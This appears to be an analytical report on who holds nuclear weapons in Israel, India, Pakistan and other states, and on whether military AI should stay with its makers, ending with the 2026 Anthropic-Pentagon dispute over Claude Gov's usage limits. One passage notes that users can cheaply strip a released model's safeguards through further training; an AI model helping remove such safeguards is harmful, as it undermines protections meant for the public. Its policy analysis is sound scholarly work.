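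In the summer of 1962 Ben-Gurion called a small, closed meeting to decide whether Israel should base its defense on nuclear weapons. Peres favored the idea, and two other politicians, Yigal Allon and Yisrael Galili, opposed it. Ben-Gurion refused to give the nuclear project extra money and approved a new armored brigade instead. The army would go on preparing for conventional war, and the nuclear program would be an insurance policy under the prime minister's control.

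His successor, Levi Eshkol, set up a secret agency in 1966 to run the weapons work. Its head, Israel Dostrovsky, also led the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him a public title. The prime minister made the final decisions on policy, while a senior defense ministry official supervised the agency from day to day. This arrangement caused no trouble at first because Eshkol was also defense minister. On 2 June 1967, with war approaching, he had to give the defense ministry to Moshe Dayan, a former chief of staff. Within hours Dayan replaced the supervising official with his own aide, Tzvi Zur. Officials hurriedly drafted a one-page document dividing authority between the two ministers.

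### The device of 1967

During the same crisis, Israeli scientists assembled two or possibly three improvised nuclear devices. Colonel Yitzhak Ya'akov, the army's senior officer for weapons development, saw the work and drew up a plan to explode one in an empty part of the eastern Sinai desert. He called the plan Shimshon, Hebrew for Samson. It was a last resort to frighten the Arab armies if Israel faced destruction.

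The plan divided control between civilians and soldiers. One helicopter would carry the device and the nuclear agency's staff, and another would carry Ya'akov's military team. Dostrovsky would be in overall charge and take orders from the prime minister, while Ya'akov would report to the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin. Rabin approved the plan, but when Cohen asked three decades later whether Rabin had the authority to approve it, Ya'akov did not seem to know. Cohen got the impression that the army never had custody of the devices.

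Israel won the war in six days without using the plan. It never came close to being carried out, according to the Wilson Center's *Yitzhak "Ya’tza" Ya’akov*, and even Ya'akov was inconsistent about how serious it had been. Cohen regards it as an improvised exercise, which seems right because the plan had no settled procedures and relied on an untested device.

Israel adopted more permanent rules after September 1969, when President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that the United States would tolerate Israel's nuclear capability if Israel neither tested nor declared it. A committee under Zur then decided that Israel would honor its pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons by leaving them unassembled, which let it claim that it literally had none. Israel kept the cores away from the aircraft and missiles, and only the nuclear agency's employees could guard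 and service the cores.

### Dayan's proposal in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and by the next day Israeli commanders feared disaster. That afternoon, according to an interview with Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to Galili, Dayan suggested that Israel prepare to demonstrate its nuclear capability. He had brought along Shalheveth Freier, the head of the nuclear agency, so that Freier could begin preparations if Meir agreed. Galili and Allon objected, and Meir "told Dayan to forget it," as reported in St. Louis Jewish Light's *Dayan asked Golda Meir to prepare nuclear option in ‘73*.

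Cohen (2013), in *New Testimony on the 1973 Yom Kippur War*, calls this an eyewitness description, but Azaryahu was not in the room and heard about the exchange from Galili later that day. The historian Adam Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, points out that an earlier account from Azaryahu put the meeting on 9 October. An Israeli counterattack failed on 8 October, so the date determines whether Dayan made his proposal before that failure or in response to it.

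Raz favors the 7th, partly because of an account by General Haim Bar-Lev, who took over the southern front during the war. Bar-Lev wrote that on that Sunday Meir told him Dayan thought Israel might have to turn to "non-conventional means." This supports the story that Dayan raised the nuclear option, although Bar-Lev also heard it secondhand.

Journalists and scholars had long claimed instead that Dayan persuaded Meir and her ministers to arm the weapons. *When Israel Stepped Back from the Brink*, from the nonproliferation research center CNS, describes that version as resting entirely on anonymous sources and circumstantial evidence. The account of Meir's refusal is better supported, since it comes from a named aide who had a known source.

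It is harder to tell whether someone readied the weapons without her approval. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, concluded that Israeli officials, "possibly at a level below the Prime Minister," had raised the readiness of the nuclear forces as a precaution. They relied mainly on William Quandt, then a White House aide, who remembered intelligence that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert. Cohen later mentioned other evidence that the nuclear agency's assets had gone to air bases. He thought Dayan might have arranged this through Zur, but found no solid proof.

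Raz doubts that it happened. Nobody else in the American government remembered the report, including Henry Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, and the researchers found no document. Raz thinks Quandt may have confused it with an event around 17 October, when Israel's chief of staff openly deployed a Jericho battery in response to Soviet missiles in Egypt. Raz takes the chief of staff's role as a sign that the battery had no nuclear warheads, because Meir or Dayan would have had to order those. This reasoning assumes that everyone was following the rules, but Quandt's memory alone is still weak evidence for a nuclear alert.

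If the alert did happen, civilian custody did little to prevent it. The rules kept the cores from the generals, but Dayan was a civilian minister, and his aide supervised the people who held the cores. Storing the parts separately was more useful. Cohen estimates that moving and assembling them would have taken hours, long enough for Meir to hear about it and intervene.

### Two ministers, coded locks and submarines

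Israel seems to have tightened these arrangements later. Ehud Barak, who had been both prime minister and defense minister, said in 2019 that two people must make all key decisions about the country's "strategic means," a euphemism for its nuclear weapons. The two are normally the prime minister and the defense minister, but if one person holds both posts, another minister must take part. Under this rule, neither Meir nor Dayan could have acted alone. Cohen also believes that Israel fitted coded locks to its warheads in the 1980s and 1990s.

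The armed forces gained a larger role in the early 1990s, when the defense ministry and the army set up a joint office for nuclear matters. Its civilian heads were retired generals, and an active-duty general served as deputy. Sometime between 2007 and 2015, the government abolished the secret agency and put all nuclear affairs under the Atomic Energy Commission, which reports to the prime minister.

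Israel also bought German-built Dolphin submarines, which outside analysts widely presume can fire nuclear missiles. Cohen asks whether the submarines carry nuclear weapons on patrol, whether the weapons are assembled, and whether sailors or civilians look after them, but he has no answers. Israel might send civilian custodians to sea with the cores, or keep the cores ashore until a crisis. Keeping them ashore would preserve the old separation, but the submarines would offer little protection against a surprise attack.

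### How the two systems compare

India kept both the warheads and much of the planning from its armed forces until 1999. Israel, by contrast, was training a few air force pilots for nuclear missions and preparing a missile base by the early 1970s, while its nuclear agency kept the cores. Israel's armed forces could therefore prepare to deliver weapons they did not hold, which India's armed forces could not do properly for most of the 1990s.

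Both countries had diplomatic reasons to keep soldiers away from the weapons, in addition to any worry about disobedient generals. India wanted to hide its program, and Israel wanted to keep at least the literal terms of its pledge to the United States. India no longer had a reason to hide its program after it tested openly in 1998, but Israel still stands by its pledge, so it has more reason than India to keep its weapons unassembled. Pakistan's army controls every part of its weapons and never needed permission from civilian agencies to assemble them.

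## What explains who ends up holding nuclear weapons?

The American armed forces took over nuclear weapons from a civilian agency. Pakistan's army controlled the program before the country had a weapon, while India and Israel kept the fissile cores with civilians for decades. Scholars have explained such differences by how quickly a state might need its weapons and how far its leaders trust the military, by what armed forces want for themselves, and by how the weapons are built. All of these explanations fit the American case fairly well, so it can't show which is right. Other nuclear states are a better test, and each explanation fails for at least two of them.

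### Feaver's two pressures

Peter Feaver set out his theory in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce, so he deduced what should shape their arrangements.

He began with the always/never dilemma. A state can favor "never" through assertive control, in which political leaders keep control of nuclear decisions and of either the weapons or the means of using them. If an attack cuts those leaders off, the weapons will probably go unused. Or the state can favor "always" through delegative control, in which commanders hold weapons they can fire. The commanders can then respond to a surprise attack, but little except their discipline prevents an unauthorized launch.

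Feaver expected two pressures to determine which of these systems a state adopts. One, which he called time-urgency, is how far leaders need the arsenal to be "ready for immediate and rapid use." It rises if war seems likely, if an enemy could destroy the weapons or the command system, or if the state's strategy depends on using the weapons early. Greater urgency should make control more delegative.

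The other pressure is the relationship between civilians and the military. Feaver called it stable where the armed forces are strong and largely run their own affairs but stay out of politics, and volatile where there have been coups or where leaders have politicized the forces to control them. Stable relations should lead to delegative control, since leaders can trust their officers, and volatile relations to assertive control.

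The theory therefore predicts that a threatened country with obedient generals will give them the weapons, and that a coup-prone country with time to spare will not. The opposite choice in either case would be evidence against the theory.

Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, argued that civil-military relations in India and Pakistan had the opposite effect from the one Feaver predicted. India had never had an attempted coup, yet civilians kept tight control of its weapons. Pakistan's army had repeatedly seized power, and it controlled the country's weapons. Arceneaux also thought urgency could not explain the difference, because the two countries share a border and each faces a stronger rival, China for India and India for Pakistan.

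His argument about urgency is the weaker of the two. Feaver had counted a state's strategy as part of urgency, and Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons early requires readier weapons than India's promise to use them only in retaliation.

India is a problem for Feaver's theory on civil-military relations, but Pakistan is harder to judge. The theory is easiest to apply when civilians are deciding how far to trust soldiers, and generals ran Pakistan's government for much of its nuclear history. A general who keeps all the weapons under one headquarters, away from junior commanders, is exercising assertive control even though the military holds them. The theory is about how far down the chain of command the weapons go, not whether civilians or soldiers hold them.

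Even in the United States, the question of who held nuclear weapons had a different answer from the question of who controlled their use. Feaver's book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes a shift from assertive to delegative control between 1953 and 1958, and a return to assertive control between 1959 and 1962. That return began in the year the armed forces gained full custody of every dispersed weapon. Kennedy's coded locks probably help explain the return.

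Feaver's theory also gives no answer when its two pressures conflict, as they do in Pakistan, where coups favor assertive control and a stronger neighbor favors delegative control. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, tried to solve this by asking when leaders give commanders the ability to fire, since every state must do so before it can use its weapons. He put the pressures in order:

- A state with a neighbor whose conventional forces are clearly superior gives commanders this ability in peacetime.
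- If its government also fears being overthrown, it waits until early in a crisis. Arceneaux calls this conditional control.
- A government that fears overthrow but has no such neighbor waits until late in a crisis.
- If neither danger exists, the result depends on how much autonomy the military has.

This scheme puts Pakistan under conditional control, which matches what outsiders know of its arrangements. But Arceneaux built the scheme after most of these states had made their choices, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it than a successful forecast.

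### What armed forces want, and what the weapon allows

In *More Will Be Worse*, a revision of a 1994 article, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a state's armed forces have biases, fixed routines and interests of their own, which can determine what the state does unless civilians keep a strong check on the military. Large organizations cannot think through every choice from scratch, so they follow standard procedures and often accept the first workable option. Their parts also compete, and a service that protects its own budget or independence may harm the military as a whole.

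Sagan was explaining why the spread of nuclear weapons would be dangerous, not who would have custody of them. But his argument implies that the armed services will want their own weapons whether or not warning time is short, and will get them wherever they have enough political influence. A politically influential military without custody would be evidence against this.

American history gives the argument some support. Short warning is a good reason to store bombs near the bombers, but it doesn't require the military to hold them. AEC civilians could look after the bombs there, as they briefly did in the 1950s, yet the armed forces still pressed for custody. The air force's objection to putting bombs on the navy's carriers also fits Sagan's picture of competing services.

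Sagan did not think military custody was inevitable. He wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals, parts stored separately from missiles and aircraft, and civilian organizations in control of the warheads.

Wellerstein counts weapon design among the causes of the American shift, because two custodians can share a bomb with a removable core but not a sealed one. If design determines custody, states with similar weapons should have similar custodians.

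### Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China

Much of the comparative evidence comes from a chapter by Arceneaux and Feaver in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022).

Britain's armed forces had custody from the start. Before Britain had any nuclear weapons, a military-led group called the Herod Committee arranged for the Royal Air Force to hold all the weapons' components. The air force received its first operational bombs in 1953 and kept both the cores and the casings. In 1969 Britain's main nuclear force moved to submarines, and the navy holds the missiles while they are on patrol. No coded lock prevents a crew from firing them. Each prime minister leaves written instructions in a safe aboard each submarine for the commander to follow if contact with the country's leaders is lost.

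France tested its first bomb in 1960. In peacetime during the Cold War, its army held short-range Pluton missiles and its air force held tactical bombs. It is less clear who held the first French weapons. The president had a code to prove that an order was genuine, but the forces could apparently launch without it. France later gave up its land-based missiles. Scholars disagree about whether its submarine crews need a code from political leaders today.

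The earliest Soviet arrangements are also unclear. By 1963, according to a raw intelligence report from the CIA (1963), an artillery directorate in the defense ministry stored and transported warheads, while the KGB, the state security service, guarded the depots and escorted warheads to the units. The main custodian now is the defense ministry's 12th Main Directorate. It was almost invisible to the public in Soviet times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *12th Main Directorate*. At air bases, its troops apparently keep custody of even fully assembled bombs until crews load them onto aircraft that are ready to take off.

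China, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, has historically stored its warheads away from its missiles. Arceneaux and Feaver wrote in 2022 that a political commissar oversees the storage sites and releases warheads to missile units only on orders from leaders of the Politburo and the Central Military Commission. They cautioned that new submarines and other modernization had made these arrangements less certain.

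The table puts these four beside the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan.

| State | First holder | Holder now | What prompted any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Army, then the civilian AEC from 1947 | Armed forces | The 1946 act, then the Soviet threat, dispersal and growing numbers |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | Unclear; military storage with KGB guards by 1963 | Defense ministry's 12th Main Directorate; crews of armed submarines | Unclear |
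| Britain | Air force | Navy | Move from bombers to submarines |
| France | Unclear; army and air force held tactical weapons in the Cold War | Submarine crews and air units | Retirement of land-based missiles |
| China | Unclear | Central storage under a political commissar, as of 2022 | No clear change |
| Israel | Civilian nuclear agency | Probably civilians; submarines unclear | No confirmed change |
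| India | Two civilian agencies | Mostly the same; perhaps 12 warheads on a submarine | Submarine patrols |
| Pakistan | Army-controlled program | Military-run Strategic Plans Division | Army takeover in 1977, before it had weapons |

### How the explanations do

Arceneaux and Feaver found that fear of conventional defeat was a better guide to who holds nuclear weapons than fear of a nuclear attack. Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea all faced enemies with stronger conventional forces, and all either gave commanders usable weapons in peacetime or apparently planned to do so early in a crisis. Fear of a nuclear attack explains little. China had a small and vulnerable arsenal and fought a border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, but it still kept warheads from its missile units.

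That explanation doesn't fit Britain, and probably doesn't fit France, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither country seems to have taken much control back from its forces. British submarines no longer keep their missiles aimed at targets in peacetime, and a launch could take days, so the need for speed can't explain why crews still hold usable weapons. Arceneaux and Feaver suggest the reason is bureaucratic inertia.

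Feaver's original claim about civil-military relations fits Britain, which trusted its military and gave it the weapons, but it does not fit India. It also fits France poorly, because an attempted coup there in 1961 directly affected the nuclear program but did not lead to lasting assertive control.

The 2022 chapter replaces this claim with two others. One is that a politically influential military will get more delegative control, and the other is that a government that fears unrest will hold its weapons more tightly. These claims explain India better, since its leaders deliberately kept officers out of nuclear decisions, and they fit China, where the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution led to tighter control. But a country that has had coups is likely to have both an influential military and a government that fears unrest, and the revised theory still doesn't establish which should matter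 more there.

The Herod Committee is the best evidence for Sagan's approach outside the United States, because British officers were arranging to get the bombs before the bombs existed. Pakistan also fits. Israel is an exception, because its armed forces had great influence over security policy but reportedly did not get the cores. South Africa, which built six bombs in the 1980s and later dismantled them, is another. Its military was politically powerful, yet the president had to send orders through both the defense and energy ministers to ready a bomb for use. A defender of Sagan could say that these militaries had little influence over nuclear matters in particular, but that argument is circular if the main evidence for it is their lack of custody.

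Weapon design is the weakest general explanation. Britain's first bombs had separate cores, as American bombs did, but the air force held all the parts. Pakistan reportedly stores its warheads in pieces, all under one military-run organization. Conversely, Russia's directorate shows that a separate custodian can look after complete bombs. South Africa seems to have designed its bombs to suit its system of control. Each came in two halves, which the government kept in separate vaults.

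Design matters much more at sea. The United States, Britain, France and Russia send missile submarines on patrol, and each crew must have its weapons aboard, although the government can still withhold a code.

### Does custody move toward the user?

The American case suggests that as forces spread out and warning time shrinks, custody moves to the people who would fire the weapons. India may be starting to make the same shift, if it has put warheads on a submarine.

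The other states don't show this pattern clearly. In Britain and Pakistan, the military controlled the weapons from the beginning. Israel and China seem to have kept most or all of their warheads apart from the units that would use them, even as missiles shortened the time available to respond. Russia still keeps its stored weapons under a separate directorate. That directorate and Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division are both military, but neither would fire the weapons, so military custody does not always mean custody by the units that would use them.

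Even in the American case, custody first moved the other way, from the army to civilians, and none of the three explanations accounts for that very well.

The first holder is a better guide to who holds the weapons later in countries where the record is reasonably clear. Britain's armed forces, Pakistan's military and Israel's civilians apparently kept the custody they started with, and India's civilian agencies have kept most of theirs. The AEC is the main exception. Custody may have stayed in the same hands out of habit, as David Lilienthal would have expected, but the conditions behind the original choice may also have lasted.

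### How far to trust the comparison

There are only ten states to compare, counting South Africa and North Korea, and scholars have proposed at least half a dozen causes. Several theories could fit so few cases equally well.

Secrecy also makes the evidence less independent than it looks. Narang (2020) points out that analysts often infer a state's command arrangements from its nuclear strategy. Anyone who assumes that India controls its weapons tightly because it plans only to retaliate cannot then use India to show that such a strategy leads to tight control. *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3*, an introduction to Narang's work, notes that outsiders also see these systems almost entirely in peacetime. Even the labels are unsettled, since Arceneaux classified Pakistan's system as delegative in 2015, but he and Feaver called it conditional in 2022.

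States could also learn from one another. Feaver expected new nuclear powers to study American and Soviet experience, and China may have had Russian help with the locks it probably uses. If one country copied another, their similar arrangements don't count as independent evidence about what causes them.

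## Is a militarily decisive AI like the bomb in the respects that settled custody?

Any government that believed an AI could decide a war would want to secure it, just as it would want to secure the bomb. That similarity matters a great deal for custody, but the two differ in most other respects. The US government built its own bombs, kept them in guarded stores and has used only two in war. Private companies build the most capable AI systems and sell access to them every day, and someone could copy a model's weights while leaving the originals in place. Most of these differences favor leaving the AI with its maker, and perhaps giving the armed forces a copy, over locking it in a store under civilian control, as the US did with its bombs in 1947.

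### The argument over the analogy

Scholars often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and American officials do too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a commission's 2024 report to Congress, which recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2."

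Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds one of them useful. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a leading AI company, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, can decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. The harm from a model would come later and less directly, through misuse. Even so, Gibbons thinks the comparison shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

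Comparing an AI company to a president who can order the use of nuclear weapons understates the company's control. Other people make and hold the president's weapons, whereas the company makes its model, holds it and decides who may use it. The company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though not one whose weights it has published. But the comparison overstates the company's freedom to act, because its head answers to a board, courts and regulators, while nobody can overrule a president's launch order.

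Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who study nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a broader objection in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026. They wrote, in a line Gibbons quotes, that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the "public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability." This matters for custody because no holder of the bomb has ever had to decide whether to let the public use it.

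In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) listed ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons, such as catastrophic risk and arms races, and ten differences, and judged the differences more important. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists discussed the comparison in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' report on that meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the analogy "informative and incomplete." Several participants disliked talk of a new Manhattan Project because the government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage it through central secrecy.

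The analogy's defenders make fairly modest claims for it. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Kluth, 2026) argues that Cold War thinking holds lessons for AI. Iskander Rehman, in a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, finds the analogy partly useful because nuclear strategists have thought harder about mutual vulnerability and escalation than people in any other field. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) recommends that people working out how to check compliance with AI agreements draw on the nuclear experience.

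Much of this debate is about treaties and inspections, but custody is mainly a domestic matter. The critics' objections to an international agency for AI therefore don't settle whether the custody precedent is useful. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

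### Who built it, and who can run it

The army built the first bombs with public money, so in 1946 Congress only had to move government property from one part of the government to another. Private firms do most of the work on AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion, presumably in today's money, and current investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion. A government that wanted custody of a company's model would have to buy it, contract for it or take it by law.

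Private ownership therefore favors the company, as does the tendency, in the nuclear states with reasonably clear records, for weapons to stay with whoever held them first. Congress could still pass something like the 1946 act for AI, but it would face opposition from large companies with customers and shareholders, whereas in 1946 there was hardly any private atomic industry to object.

The companies also have most of the necessary skill. The armed forces gained custody of the bomb partly by learning to do the AEC's work within a few years. They could probably learn to run a finished AI model at least as quickly, given enough compute, but improving it would be much harder.

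Bradbury argued in 1948 that the AEC should keep the bombs because new designs would soon require rebuilding them. That argument lost its force within about two years. The same argument would probably hold for longer with AI, since companies improve their models continually and a copy in military hands would soon fall behind. This favors leaving the model with the company, or having the company's engineers keep working on the military's copy.

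### Storage and copying

Early bombs could sit in a depot far from the bombers, which made a separate civilian custodian practical. AI makes this separation easier where there is a reliable network, because officers can use a model remotely without holding its weights. But a drone or submarine that is out of contact would need its own copy on board, just as a missile submarine needs its warheads. Remote use therefore favors a separate custodian for models used at headquarters, but not for those used by forces that must operate on their own.

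Being able to copy a model changes the dispute more. The AEC no longer had a bomb once it handed it to the armed forces, but a company could give them a copy of a model and still have the model itself. The company would therefore have less reason to resist than the AEC had in 1948, and the armed forces could get what they wanted without anyone deciding who should be the sole custodian.

The disadvantage is that copies are hard to account for, and accounting is part of a custodian's job. A custodian who counts bombs will notice if one is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also depends on physical accounting. According to Panda and McKeon, its core purpose in verification is to detect in time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material.

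Klyman and Piliero point out that it is fairly easy to notice a country moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders. But once a company has released a model openly, almost nothing can stop it spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. Every extra holder of a secret model, including the armed forces, gives thieves another place to steal it from. This is a reason to keep holders few and to choose the one that guards secrets best, which may be a government agency.

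A custodian could count chips instead. Klyman and Piliero consider chips the one part of AI that governments can control, because few countries can make ones powerful enough to train advanced models. Panda, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, warns against treating compute as equivalent to uranium or plutonium. Inspectors can use physics to work out roughly how much nuclear material a bomb requires. Estimating how much compute makes an AI dangerous is much harder, because data, training methods and system design matter too.

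### Daily use and civilian value

A bomb can deter an enemy while it sits in storage, but an AI system does nothing useful until someone runs it. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable identified eight possible roles for AI in nuclear forces alone, including maintenance, planning, communications and watching for missile launches, and much of this work is routine.

Presidents can keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves because it almost never arises. No president could approve each use of an AI system that thousands of officers consulted all day. The president would have to set general rules and leave the people running the system to apply them, so custody and use authority, which are separate for the bomb, would be hard to keep apart.

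Constant use of a model gives the armed forces a good reason to want their own copy. It also gives an outside custodian more power than the AEC had. The AEC could only hold back a bomb until the president ordered its release, but a company running a model for the military could allow some uses and refuse others. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards in early 2026 arose from this possibility.

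A finished bomb also had no civilian use, so locking it up deprived the public of nothing useful. Nuclear power was useful, but governments could separate it from weapons fairly well. As Klyman and Piliero explain, a country can run a reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and AI has no such dividing line. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, largely because AI is a general-purpose technology.

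This is a strong argument against giving the armed forces or a secret civilian agency sole possession of AI, because everyone else would lose its benefits. It is a weaker argument against giving them a copy. It would also be weaker if a company built a model specifically for war and never offered it to the public, because that model would be much more like the bomb.

### How fast a response has to be

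Bombs left central depots partly because warning times had shortened and transporting the bombs was slow. But officers with a working connection can reach an AI model on another continent in seconds, so distance alone is a weak reason to give them custody of it.

However, an enemy could cut the connection to the AI or destroy the data center that runs it. The AEC's few well-guarded depots became a weakness once the Soviet Union could bomb them, and the armed forces would have a similar reason to want copies of an AI at several protected sites.

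Speed probably matters more for use authority. During a fast cyberattack there might be no time to ask a senior official how to respond, so leaders would have to give permission in advance, as Eisenhower did for air defense in 1956. In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman warns that AI could act faster than people can judge and start an escalation nobody intended, unless its designers include human overrides and deliberate delays. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that slow human communication can help countries step back from a nuclear crisis.

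### Would any AI be decisive?

The comparison so far assumes that an AI could decide a war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) question whether one could do so against a nuclear-armed country. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

They accept that the only country with AGI might win a conventional war against all the others. It could put the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists to work on new weapons, fly huge numbers of autonomous drones and overwhelm its enemies' computer defenses. It might even attack before its rivals had AGI. But if a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the attacker would risk destruction. Unless AGI could take away that ability, the winner of the AI race would not "rule the world."

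Goldstein and Salib give several reasons why nuclear arsenals might survive. The weapons use old and fairly simple technology and are not connected to networks, so an AI could not hack them directly. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Better sensors might not find the submarines, because the sea distorts and weakens the sounds they make. The systems that transmit launch orders, however, may be more vulnerable.

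Threatened countries could also adapt. The United States could give launch authority to more people, in case drones assassinated the president. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that would fire automatically, perhaps unless someone kept sending a signal to stop them. A weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile where it was stored, which no missile defense could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. Giving launch authority to more people is a form of predelegation, so one country's advances in AI could lead another to loosen its control over nuclear weapons.

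Other writers think AI could defeat deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Goldstein and Salib cite, predicts that superintelligent AI will use sensors to locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview on the subject, says AI might also defeat deterrence by disabling command networks or improving missile defenses.

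The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes a more gradual route. It argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then build forces capable of a disarming first strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. This is a good reply to Goldstein and Salib's point about adaptation, because a country that fell behind in AI might not have enough time or money to protect its arsenal.

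In the Modern War Institute essay, Rehman expects any such lead to be short-lived. AI might detect a submarine from its wake or from slight changes in water temperature, but it could also direct fleets of underwater decoys. The attacker also has the harder task, because it would have to destroy almost every weapon at the first attempt, while the defender would need only a few to survive. AI may one day be able to disarm a nuclear power, but a government could not be sure of that until it tried.

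Goldstein and Salib expect that, if nuclear deterrence holds, the country with the best AI will win proxy wars and start more of them. Its rivals would lose influence abroad but could still defend their own territory. Commanders would then use the AI constantly in conventional wars, much as they use aircraft or intelligence. That would strengthen the armed forces' claim to a copy and weaken the case for a special civilian custodian.

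The bomb was not fully decisive in the 1940s, since the American monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade. American leaders still made special arrangements for its custody because they believed it was unlike other weapons. Governments that believe the same of an AI might also make special arrangements for its custody long before a war tests it, even if it could not defeat a nuclear power.

The belief that an AI is militarily decisive might take much longer to form. Hiroshima revealed the bomb to the world in a day, and within two months Congress was debating who should control atomic energy. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may instead improve in steps and spread gradually, as electricity did. A rival's progress would also be harder to detect, because a new AI model leaves no airborne trace like the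 radioactive particles that American aircraft collected from the first Soviet test in 1949. Without a clear moment when an AI becomes decisive, Congress may have no obvious occasion to pass a law like the 1946 act, and the company that built the system could keep it by default.

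## Who holds the most capable American AI in 2026, and which parts of government have reached for it?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other private companies train the most capable American models, keep the weights, and run the models on computers they own or rent. In 2026 the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House all claimed some power over those models. Mostly they wanted access before release, a veto on release, or control over use. None of them publicly tried to take sole possession of a model, the way the AEC took over the army's bombs in 1947.

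### The copy the Pentagon already had

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, describes the arrangement. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what officers typed into it. The model could not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before anyone used it.

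The Pentagon could therefore use a copy of the model that its maker could not access. This was close to possession, although the copy ran on other companies' platforms and the Pentagon had no right to the next version.

Anthropic's contract allowed military officers to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them, but the one monitoring tool in Claude Gov just recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

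### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the secretary of defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

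Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

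Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had written the memorandum justifying it. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close." The email suggests the designation was at least partly a way to get better terms.

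The dispute was over who controlled the AI's use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Michael later said that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission whenever the Pentagon needed an exception to either of the two limits. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy.

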